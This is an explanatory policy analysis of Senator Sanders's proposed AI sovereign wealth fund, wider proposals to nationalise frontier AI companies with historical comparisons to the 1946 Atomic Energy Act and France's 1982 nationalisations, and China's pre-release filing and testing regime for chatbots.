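*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, puts the fund at $7 trillion "at current valuations". This implies that the covered businesses are worth $14 trillion, because the fund would own half of them. It says a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 343 million residents.

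The bill does not guarantee anyone that money, though. It authorises Congress to appropriate 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs, and Congress could spend the money on housing or health care instead of cheques.

It is also unclear where the cash would come from. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Because private shareholders would own the other half, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. All the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, paid about $630 billion in 2024. If AI companies paid out 1.2% of their value, a fairly typical rate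 for that index, the fund could give each resident about $245.

The $7 trillion figure also depends on valuations holding after the tax. In principle they could, since the tax takes nothing out of the companies and only doubles the number of shares. But investors would probably pay less for a company whose directors may put other goals ahead of profit, and which has to give away a share for each one it sells. An AI crash unrelated to the bill would also lower valuations.

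| Companies' total value after the tax | Fund's half | 5% of the fund | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 trillion | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 |
| $10 trillion | $5 trillion | $250 billion | $730 |
| $7 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $510 |
| $3.5 trillion | $1.75 trillion | $88 billion | $255 |

Sanders's office says that if valuations fall, the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but families who had come to rely on the payments would lose income, and the fund would hold stock in only one industry. Alaska's oil-financed fund, one of the senator's models, spreads its investments much more widely, yet its annual payment fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

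### The claim to a share of the wealth

Sanders's main argument for sharing the wealth is that developers trained their models on humanity's books, songs, code and conversations without permission or payment. The bill calls AI a "public resource" for this reason. Courts already handle part of this complaint. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, although the judge had found that training on lawfully bought books was legal. Sanders's claim is broader because it also covers people whose contributions are too small to sue over, such as answers on a web forum.

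Those people did contribute something, but it is hard to justify this particular bill on that basis. Many of them live abroad, and the fund would pay only Americans. Nvidia makes chips, which are not trained on anyone's writing, yet it would owe half its AI business. The argument also does not justify a public share of 50% rather than 5%.

Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports a further objection from Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the Cato Institute, that the senator's examples, the Norway and Alaska funds, hold revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. A defender of the bill can answer that public ownership of oil was a political choice. Norway's parliament gave the state the rights to minerals under its seabed in 1963, years before anyone found a large oil field there. But that timing also supports DeHaven's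 objection, because the oil companies knew the terms before they invested.

Job loss is a reason to share the wealth regardless of who wrote the training data. In July, about 200 economists and computer scientists, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned that AI could displace workers on a large scale (Schena 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*). The federal government relies heavily on taxes on wages, so its revenue would fall just as more people needed help. The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, whose article *Sharing the Algorithm* was the model for the bill, see stock in AI companies as a replacement for that revenue.

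The Washington Free Beacon's *Bernie Sanders Proposes To Seize Half-Ownership of Large AI Firms* asks why AI should owe such a tax when other technologies that displace workers do not. The best answer is that displaced workers can usually look for work in another trade, but this would not help much if AI took over most trades at once. That is a forecast, however, and the bill would take the stock whether or not it came true.

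An ordinary tax might serve both arguments. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier agree with Senator Sanders's aims but would pursue them separately. To share the wealth, they suggest taxing the energy that data centres use, as Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed, or the tokens that models process. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic would have to hand over stock under the bill, has suggested funding income support with taxes on AI companies or higher taxes on capital gains.

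To match the senator's promise, a cash tax would have to raise $350 billion, more than three-quarters of the roughly $450 billion that the whole federal corporate income tax raised in the 2025 fiscal year. Taking stock also has some other advantages. A company with no profits can still pay in shares, and it cannot reduce what it owes by reporting its profits in a tax haven. The public would also benefit automatically if AI became far more valuable than anyone expects.

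But those reasons support taking shares, not voting rights, because non-voting shares would pay the same dividends and rise in value just as much. The tax scholar Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, doubts that the shares would raise much money. AI companies seldom pay dividends, so the government would have to sell its shares to get cash and might eventually run out. Avi-Yonah still supports a public stake because it could help the state regulate the companies.

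### The claim to a share of the control

Sanders argues that a few very rich people are making decisions that will transform everyone's life, and that nobody gave them the right to make them. This complaint is a version of the autonomy argument against unchecked power, and it would apply even if AI never made a profit. A tax would not resolve it, because the same owners would still decide what to build.

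The government can gain control of a company without owning half of it. Avi-Yonah recommends a "golden share", which lets its holder veto certain decisions whatever the share's financial value. The Trump administration obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025 and used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to the R Street Institute. Steelworkers in Illinois may think this is what public control is for, but Thierer considers the intervention a warning about what officials would do with AI companies.

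Thierer doubts that officials know enough to direct an industry. He also argues that public ownership would turn business decisions into political ones. Companies would work to please officials instead of customers, and officials would protect those companies from new competitors. He worries most about speech, because a government with a stake in AI companies could influence their models' output. He cites the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened broadcasters' licences over news coverage he disliked.

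David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until this spring, shares this fear. He warned conservatives about a "Central Government AI" with "totalistic power over information, decision-making, and human behavior." He also joked that he could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax" on AI executives who had predicted mass unemployment, Fortune (2026) reported.

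The bill offers a fairly direct route to what Sacks describes. The commission would elect directors, the directors would choose a chief executive, and the chief executive would decide what the model refuses to discuss. The commission could do this at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, since it would have directors at all three, and a user who noticed the bias would have no large American competitor to switch to.

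Supporters can reply that private owners already have this power and do not have to explain how they use it. Elon Musk can change what xAI's chatbot says about politics without asking anyone. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, and the First Amendment would forbid its members, as public officials, to order censorship. Those are better safeguards than users have against Musk, but users also have some protection because Musk does not control his competitors. The senator's office complains that "fewer than a dozen Big Tech oligarchs" dictate the future of AI, but the bill would give seven commissioners half the votes in all their companies.

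Nathan Sanders and Schneier prefer a "public option", in which public models compete with private ones. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model that researchers at public universities trained on public supercomputers. They admit it does not seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a model gives people an alternative to the oligarchs without giving the government influence over every other model. But it would not let the public stop a private company from building something dangerous, so it answers only part of the senator's complaint.

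### When the regulator owns the company

Nathan Sanders and Schneier mainly object that ownership would give the government a reason to go easy on AI companies. If the fund gains whenever Nvidia's value rises, its managers will want Nvidia to sell more chips, even where export controls or safety rules would limit sales. DeHaven makes a similar point from the libertarian side, arguing that the government already buys from, taxes and investigates these companies and can prosecute them, and would now also profit from their success.

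The conflict this incentive creates would be small for the rules that governments usually consider but large for the drastic measures that some people think survival requires. A modest safety rule that lowered the companies' value by 2% would cost the fund an estimated $140 billion and reduce the annual payment by about $20 a person, which few voters would notice. A long pause in development that halved the companies' value would reduce the annual payment by about $510 a person.

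Experience in Alaska suggests that voters would defend the payments. Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half in 2016 to help close a budget deficit, and in 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship on a promise to restore it.

The bill does try to limit the conflict. Its directors must promote public safety and have no duty to maximise profit, and it forbids using the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company. But Congress, not the commission, writes the country's safety laws, and its members would hear from constituents about smaller cheques. Congress could also use other money to bail out a company. Quartz reports one senator's concern that a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would tempt the government to rescue the company and neglect safety rules in the meantime.

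The government already has a milder form of this conflict, because it collects 21% of corporate profits in tax. Avi-Yonah cites the economist Dean Baker, who describes the corporate tax as a partnership between the government and the company. Avi-Yonah also points to an opposing pressure, because voters might blame a government that part-owned an AI company for any serious harm the company caused. That could make officials more careful, but it could also make them hide the harm.

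### A tax or a taking?

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog whose writers are mostly libertarian or conservative, argues that seizing half of a company's stock is plainly confiscation. If a court agreed, the plan would fail because the government would owe shareholders about $7 trillion, more than its annual revenue.

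However, the bill calls the measure a tax, and courts do not normally treat taxes as takings. The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, a defense of the bill by academics, argues that a government can collect taxes in goods as well as money. It cites a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds.

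A later case weakens this precedent. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for the raisins it demanded from growers, which in one year came to 47% of the crop. The Court distinguished the Maryland case because the oysters had belonged to the state. The legal question therefore depends on the senator's claim that AI draws on a public resource. If human knowledge belonged to the public as Maryland's oysters did, the tax would look like payment for using it. But no American court has said that the government owns what its citizens have written.

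The bill's defenders can also argue that the government would take new shares, not anyone's existing ones. A judge may not find this distinction persuasive, because each existing share would lose half its claim on the company. The tax might also fail as a "direct" tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. That would be unworkable here. The bill calls the tax an excise on AI activity, but bases the amount on the company's stock rather than on how much AI business the company does.

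In a June 2026 survey, about seven in ten Americans supported transferring half of the companies' stock, according to Schena. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### The Trump administration's equity talks

The Trump administration has also considered owning part of the AI industry, though not for socialist reasons. By July 2026 it had made 30 investment deals in strategic industries, worth $27 billion by Schena's count, including a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel. In June Trump told reporters that Americans could become partners in AI companies, and said that he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on the economics, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). However, Trump was discussing voluntary stakes, and people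 in the industry had suggested stakes of 1% to 5%.

The president's advisers disagreed about what to do with the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in Trump Accounts, the government's new savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*. In early July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company and wanted other developers to do the same. Those talks were at a very early stage. A source told Reuters that the administration had not discussed a stake with Anthropic.

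A 5% stake in all the companies Sanders's bill covers would be worth $700 billion at the same valuations. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each resident about $100. OpenAI says it wants the public to share in the gains from AI, but Nathan Sanders and Schneier suspect that AI billionaires also expect to get back more in favourable policy than they give up in stock.

A voluntary stake would avoid the constitutional problem if it really was voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* noted that OpenAI's offer became public days after the government had delayed the model's release. A company that needs the government's permission to sell its product can't easily refuse the government a share. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that a government that owned a share would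 also gain from approving the company's next model.

The smaller stake would give officials less influence on the board and less to gain from lenient regulation. But Sanders's bill at least sets out who would vote the shares, requires them to publish their votes, and bars them from owning AI stock or taking jobs at the companies soon after they leave. The administration has taken its existing stakes through separate agencies, and Schena notes that the government has no rule set in advance for how it must use the income.

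## Full public ownership: proposals to nationalise the AI companies

Some critics of the AI industry think the 50% stake in Sanders's bill would still leave private owners with too much power. By mid-2026 socialists, economists and national security writers had proposed that the state own or run frontier AI outright, and some executives took the prospect seriously. Alex Karp, who runs the defence contractor Palantir, said in June he had been warning technology leaders for six months that "we're going to be nationalized" (Fortune, 2026).

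### What each proposal would take

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the American government to seize the AI companies without paying for them. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former economist at the International Monetary Fund, argued in May for nationalising parts of the industry. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026), a column in Singapore's *Straits Times*, sets out their case and rejects most of it.

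Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a fund that invests in AI, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would start its own superintelligence project. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who opposed the senator's plan to take stock in the companies, would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic only if they failed. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the companies' models lose their value within months and that cheaper rivals keep prices down, so investors may never get their money back.

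| Proposal | What the state would take | Who would run it | Problem that ownership should solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackerman | The AI companies, for nothing | The federal government, perhaps through the Pentagon | Private citizens control a weapon |
| Baig and Annett | Parts of the industry, or much of its stock | Public authorities, as with nuclear weapons and central banks | A few companies turn wealth into political power |
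| Aschenbrenner | Control of the leading laboratories' work, not necessarily their shares | A government chain of command, with companies as contractors | Start-ups cannot keep out foreign spies |
| Schneier and Sanders | OpenAI and Anthropic, after a crash | National laboratories for research, local or regional utilities for computing | The market may not pay for a useful service |

### A weapon in private hands

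*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) treats ownership as a question of sovereignty. Ackerman thinks that if a handful of people hold a weapon that could kill or impoverish everyone else, the public must take it from them without compensation. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." Ackerman writes that outsiders cannot tell whether the laboratories are building a machine that could cause human extinction or inflating their share price.

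Inspectors with access to the laboratories could check much of this without the state owning them. States also rarely need to own arms factories to control weapons. Private companies build America's missiles, but the government decides who may buy them and keeps the finished product. Ackerman's best answer would be that a missile maker hands over the weapon, while an AI developer keeps the model, runs it every day and rents it to millions of people.

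He would prefer to use the Defense Production Act, but it no longer lets a president requisition property. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier piece from his newsletter, Forever Wars, acknowledges a second obstacle, the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling that President Truman could not seize the steel mills on his own authority during a labour dispute. The piece suggests waiting until the companies need a rescue, then offering contract prices "just pennies shy of confiscatory" or putting them into receivership, in which an appointed administrator takes over. It also proposes adding seats to the Supreme Court if the judges block the plan.

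The steel ruling protects others besides oligarchs, since a president who could ignore it could also seize a newspaper or a union's headquarters. Ackerman objects that AI is becoming embedded in the security state, yet his plan would give operational control of the data centres to the military, under the same department that blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to drop its ban on mass domestic surveillance.

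### The comparison with nuclear weapons and central banks

The DBS podcast *AI and National Interest with Dr. Anthony Annett* lists four grounds for public ownership: public safety, strategic importance, fair distribution and a "common imperative." Its two economists, Baig and Annett, compare AI to nuclear technology, which they say states control because it can power a city or destroy one. But private companies own most American reactors and run them under federal licences, so the comparison supports licensing at least as well as ownership.

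Their argument about power is harder to address through regulation. A licensed developer can still make its owners enormously rich, and they can spend the money on elections. Public ownership would prevent those fortunes, but it would give officials a new kind of power. A central bank is presumably an attractive model because its governors serve fixed terms and ministers cannot give them orders. However, central banks usually have a narrow goal that outsiders can measure, such as 2% inflation. Citizens would have no comparable number for judging whether a public AI developer was doing its job.

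Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded, as with street lighting. Markets supply too few public goods because people can enjoy them without paying. An AI model meets only the first condition, because its developer can easily exclude non-subscribers. Safety research is much closer to a public good, since everyone benefits from a method that prevents disasters, but a state can fund that research without buying a company.

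Khanna objects that "AI" covers several industries. The case for state ownership is strongest for the frontier models, which could do catastrophic harm, and weakest for the thousands of small firms that build applications, where competition does most good. Chips and data centres raise questions of supply, which export controls and testing standards can handle. He adds that a state can control access to uranium but not to code, which has already spread to laptops around the world. That is true of older and smaller models, but the weights of a new frontier model are stored on a few companies' servers, so a government could still take control of them.

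### A Manhattan Project for AI

Aschenbrenner argues for government control because he expects superintelligence to decide the military balance between the United States and China, and he doubts that any start-up could keep Chinese intelligence from stealing it. He also thinks a weapon of this kind needs a chain of command that ends with elected leaders. The companies might survive as contractors, much as Lockheed Martin works for the Pentagon.

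A government could meet part of this concern by setting security standards for private laboratories and helping to guard them, as it does for contractors that handle secrets. Ownership has an advantage only if companies cannot or will not comply. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that nationalisation would make America lose the AI race, according to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026). Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, thinks the government would probably damage what it was trying to control, as reported in *What AI nationalization could really look like*.

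In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who all had ties to AI companies, warned that China would notice a vast American project and might sabotage it or start its own. Their warning matters to anyone who wants public ownership for safety, because Aschenbrenner wants the state to take over partly to beat China.

### The socialist argument

The journalist Garrison Lovely tried to interest the left in these risks with *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a 2024 cover story in the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*. He spent five months on it and interviewed or wrote to about three dozen people. He says in *My Cover Story in Jacobin* that socialists who ignore what future AI could do are giving up their say in how it develops. The cover story and the debate that followed contain three connected arguments.

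According to the first, the profit motive drives the race. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all began with a mission to build AI safely, and all came to depend on investors or a parent company. When DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, Google raised their pay and they stayed. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had a legal duty to humanity rather than to investors, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in the company, offered jobs to all its staff, and Altman returned within five days. Lovely found that the board had acted because it distrusted Altman, not because of an immediate danger. The episode is therefore weak evidence that investors overruled a safety decision, but better evidence that a board without financial backing cannot control a company that needs billions of dollars.

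The second argument is that competition makes caution unprofitable, whatever a company's leaders intend. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google declared a "code red" and later released its own chatbot, Bard, over the objections of its staff. Suppose a three-month delay for testing would cost a developer $5 billion in lost sales and prevent $20 billion in expected harm. If the developer would have to pay for only $1 billion of that harm, waiting would leave it $4 billion worse off. A public owner could weigh the full $20 billion against the lost sales.

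A rule that made every developer wait would also remove the reward for going first. Socialists reply that such rules arrive late and that rich companies help to write them. In Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), the economist Peter Dorman thinks governments can regulate how people use AI but can hardly regulate from outside how companies train it. He calls the attempt "a game of never-ending catch-up." A state that owned the developer could get information as the work happened, from people who had no profits to protect. The absence of a profit motive is the main advantage, because governments can also require private companies to supply information, as California does.

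Lovely's third argument is that AI could take away workers' bargaining power. Workers can bargain because employers need them, and a strike hurts employers because the work stops. The owner of an AI that could do most jobs would no longer have to bargain, because the AI would need no wages and could not join a union. Jacobin's *Humanity Needs Democratic Control of AI* (2025) argues that AI systems pursue the goals of whoever controls what the economist Maximilian Kasy calls the "means of prediction." Workers could lose this power well before mass unemployment. Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026) expects employers to use AI to turn skilled jobs into lower-paid, less skilled ones, even if AI creates more jobs than it destroys in the short term.

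Income support could replace the lost wages but not the lost bargaining power, since people who live on a payment depend on whoever sets it. This is the socialists' strongest reason for preferring public ownership to taxation. The argument holds only if citizens control the state that owns the machines, because a government that no longer needs its people's labour or taxes has less reason to listen to them.

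### A takeover after a crash

In Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Dustin Guastella argues that if taxpayers have to rescue the AI industry, they should own it. La Haine's *¿Se debe nacionalizar la inteligencia artificial?*, a Spanish version of the essay, uses General Motors as his example. The US government held as much as 61% of the company after the 2008 crisis, but it sold the shares and the public got no lasting return. In 2023 the company spent $10 billion buying back its own stock.

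A crash would lower the price of buying the companies, but they would still be expensive to run. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were spending roughly $90 billion a year on computing, nearly half of the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders say Congress spends on all research and development. Customers would cover part of the bill, and Schneier and Sanders propose to save money by ending duplicate training runs. Those savings would shrink if Google and others kept competing.

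Guastella rejects a ban on AI because new companies abroad would take over the work. By the same reasoning, nationalisation could improve safety only to a limited extent, because foreign developers would overtake a public industry that slowed down.

### Socialists who do not want the state to own AI

Several other socialists disagree with Guastella. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for more public ownership than the half Senator Sanders proposes, but Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) answers that a state-owned company can be as remote from ordinary people as a private one. It argues that the people AI affects most, above all workers, should decide how companies develop and use it. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a Trotskyist publication, accuses both Trump and Sanders of seeking "the fusion of the capitalist state with the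 AI monopolies."

The second of those *Jacobin* essays discusses the economist Cecilia Rikap, who sees a "nationalist trap" in American ownership because the models also draw on the data of people in other countries. She wants international democratic control. The safety example above supports her position. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if the $20 billion of harm fell evenly on everyone, a government that cared only about its own citizens would count about $800 million of it, which is less than the private developer counted.

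Worker control could mean ownership by the developer's own staff or control by workers in the industries that use AI. Staff who owned the developer would have much the same reasons to hurry as its investors do now. In 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned, when they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Workers in the industries that use AI would protect different interests, but they have no obvious way to vote on a training run.

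Giving workers seats on company boards is a more modest option. In Clearer Thinking's *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?* (2024), Lovely credits Germany's law on worker directors with helping wages keep up with productivity. But a 2021 study by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining found that worker directors neither raised wages nor reduced investment. The study compared German companies founded just before and just after a 1994 reform, which exempted new companies from having to give workers a third of board seats.

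*Socialist Co-Ops Against Silicon Valley Empires* (Tortorici and Scholz, 2026) favours co-operatives on the grounds that public agencies have lost too much money and staff to do the job. Dorman proposes purpose trusts, which would hold the companies to serve a stated aim instead of shareholders. Different trusts could pursue different aims, so no single ministry would decide what AI is for. But OpenAI tried something similar with its nonprofit board, which failed once the company needed outside capital. The trusts would need another source of money on the same scale, and they might still race one another.

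Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) rejects all these forms of ownership. It argues that investors pay for AI to make workers' knowledge cheap, and that a public owner would inherit technology built for that purpose. The argument is persuasive for software that monitors warehouse staff, but less so for a model that helps a patient understand a diagnosis.

### Public models beside private ones

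As long as private AI companies exist, Schneier and Sanders prefer public models that compete with them, and they note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories. In *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026), Schneier argues that Canada should do the same, because a data centre that an American company builds in Canada is still subject to American law.

Switzerland's Apertus shows what such a project can do at present. Unlike the leading companies, its makers published the weights, code and details of the training data. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so this version needed about 6 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the level at which California's law begins to apply.

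Money alone may not be enough for the public sector to catch up with private AI companies. In a critique of the paper *The National Security Case for Public AI*, which has the same title, Lockwood argues that the public sector cannot reproduce what the whole AI industry has done, and cannot "invest" its way out of a shortage of skilled people. A model well behind the frontier can still serve schools and hospitals that do not want to depend on a foreign company.

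### The atomic monopoly of 1946

The United States has put a dangerous new technology entirely under public ownership once before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the bomb plants and laboratories from the army and owned all the material that could fuel a weapon.

The takeover cost little because taxpayers had already paid about $2 billion for the Manhattan Project. The chemical company DuPont had built the plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Private owners lost mainly patents, for which the Act promised compensation. In 1953 the government paid the physicist Enrico Fermi and his co-inventors $300,000 for their method of slowing neutrons, which reactors relied on. By contrast, private investors have paid for most of the work on AI, and according to Guastella they planned to put some $700 billion into it in 2026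 alone.

Under public ownership, contractors still employed most of the workers. The commission started with about 4,000 civilian employees and 38,000 contractors' staff. Public ownership also did not end the arms race. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, and the American stockpile grew from about ten weapons in 1946 to more than 31,000 in 1967. A private industry might have built just as many for the same customer. But the arms race did not depend on the profit motive, which seriously weakens the claim that removing that motive would end the race in AI.

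OODA Loop, a technology and security site, blames the commission for putting weapons ahead of electricity, and thinks electricity could otherwise have become almost free. The criticism of the commission's priorities is fair, but the claim about electricity is doubtful, since no country has produced nuclear power at anything like that price. Congress let private companies own reactors from 1954.

Critics inside the programme could not take their work elsewhere. In 1949 a committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered the work to continue, and in 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, which ended his influence on nuclear policy. The Act also made it a crime to reveal atomic secrets. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, could leave OpenAI and start a competitor, and Coxon could denounce his employer in public.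 Under a single state developer working in secret, critics could not start a competitor, and denouncing their employer in public might be a crime.

### The French nationalisations of 1982

France's case is closer to AI in one respect, because the state bought companies that private shareholders had built. François Mitterrand's government nationalised five industrial groups, 39 banks and two finance companies in February 1982. A month earlier, the constitutional court had accepted nationalisation in principle but ruled that the first offer to shareholders was too low. Shareholders received state-backed bonds worth roughly 40 billion francs, about 1% of France's annual output.

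Ackerman says he learned of these "huge payments" only after his column appeared, when readers assumed he wanted to imitate them. If OpenAI and Anthropic were worth $1 trillion each, buying them at market price would cost about 6% of America's annual output. Funding the purchase with bonds at 4.5% would cost $90 billion a year in interest. American law, like French law, requires compensation, so Ackerman's plan would need a constitutional change or judges much more willing to defer to the government.

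France's 1982 nationalisations had mixed results. Rhône-Poulenc, Thomson and Pechiney had been losing money, but they returned to profit by the mid-1980s after the state invested in them and they cut jobs. The computer maker Bull, which the state hoped would rival IBM, was losing billions of francs again by the early 1990s. A 1983 law gave employees up to a third of the board seats at large public companies, though it did not prevent the job cuts. A conservative government began selling the companies in 1986, so some of them were publicly owned for only four years. Anyone who wants public ownership as a permanent safeguard against private power has to allow for a later government reversing it.

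In 1981, before the law passed, executives at the bank Paribas helped to move its Swiss and Belgian subsidiaries out of the state's reach. An AI company would find this easier, because its most valuable assets are files and people. A government could guard the files, but Schneier and Sanders themselves say that a frontier model loses its value within months. The state would then need the researchers who can build the next one.

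The two writers would pay those researchers on the civil service scale, which mostly stops just below $200,000 a year, and let anyone dissatisfied leave. Some would stay because of their convictions, as many scientists did at Los Alamos during the war. If enough others left for Google or foreign laboratories, the public would be left with data centres and an ageing model. Someone who wants frontier development to slow down everywhere would mind this less, but the researchers would probably continue their work elsewhere.

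### The state as referee

Khanna wants the state to regulate AI development instead of leading it, and to provide "sandboxes," supervised settings in which companies can test new tools. He argues that governments reward caution and accountability, while breakthroughs come from quick experiments that often fail. He accepts that state laboratories might produce safer AI, but says it would also be slower and less capable. In Singapore, where firms mostly build applications on other countries' models, he thinks state ownership would deter investors without making anyone safer.

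Khanna's main objection is that nationalisation would slow progress, but many people who fear frontier AI would gladly accept slower progress in exchange for safety, so for them the objection is partly an argument in favour. The outside regulator he prefers would also have to understand the technology, which Dorman doubts an outsider can do. Still, publicly owned AI companies would need an outside regulator too. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and judged its safety, and Congress abolished it in 1974 largely because those two jobs conflicted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the safety work, can shut down a private reactor but not most of the government's own nuclear weapons plants, where an independent safety board can only make recommendations.

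## State direction of private developers: China's approval system

China's government directs its AI developers without owning most of them. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are private companies, but officials must accept a chatbot before any of them can release it to the public in mainland China. Supporters of state control can point to this as evidence that a government can direct an industry without owning it. The system is also the main working example of pre-release approval for AI.

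### From a finished model to a public service

China has no single AI statute, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*. Its ministries write separate rules for each kind of technology, which lets them respond faster, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes. The most important rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures, issued in July 2023 by seven government bodies led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

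The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. The first draft required a security assessment for every such service, but the final text requires one only for services that have "public opinion" properties or could mobilise people (Library of Congress, 2023). In practice, a general-purpose chatbot nearly always falls into this category.

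The start-up then tests its model against a national standard that took effect in November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the English text as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image, and nine are forms of discrimination. The other 14 range from copyright infringement and invasion of privacy to inaccurate medical answers. The company writes its own bank of at least 2,000 questions about these risks and tests the model on samples from it and two smaller banks.

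| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that contain none of the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | It refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type | 96% acceptable |

The questions that a general-purpose model should answer have to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs," so the model cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics and has to give acceptable answers. But because the company chooses the questions, it can put the most dangerous topics in the bank of questions the model should refuse.

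Next, the start-up files the service with the CAC's provincial office and its algorithm with the central office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Officials also test the models by asking them questions. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that one company failed its first attempt without being given a clear reason, asked its competitors what to change, and passed after several months.

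By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports 48 more in January and February. Digital Policy Alert also reports 72 in March and April, bringing the total to 868. A company that only builds an app on another company's filed model goes through a simpler local registration.

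Formally, the start-up is filing documents rather than applying for a licence, so the Measures set out no grounds for refusal, no deadline for a decision and no appeal procedure of their own. After the launch, regulators can require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. They can suspend the service if a violation is serious or the company refuses to correct it.

The Measures do not apply to a company that develops and uses a model without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese developer could therefore run a powerful model internally for months without filing anything. Kwon and Casper found a similar gap in American bills. Research ethics rules from 2023 fill a small part of the gap in China. For some projects, such as highly autonomous decision systems for settings where people could get hurt, they require outside experts to conduct a second review after the institution's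 own ethics committee has conducted the first.

### Labels, companions and exports

Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. A synthetic video must carry a visible notice and a hidden one in its metadata, and social media platforms must check for the hidden one. A user can ask for a copy without the visible notice, but the provider must then keep a record for six months. Shanghai's regulators ran special enforcement campaigns against generative AI companies in late 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* says enforcement intensified in 2026, driven by the labelling rules and new rules for particular sectors.

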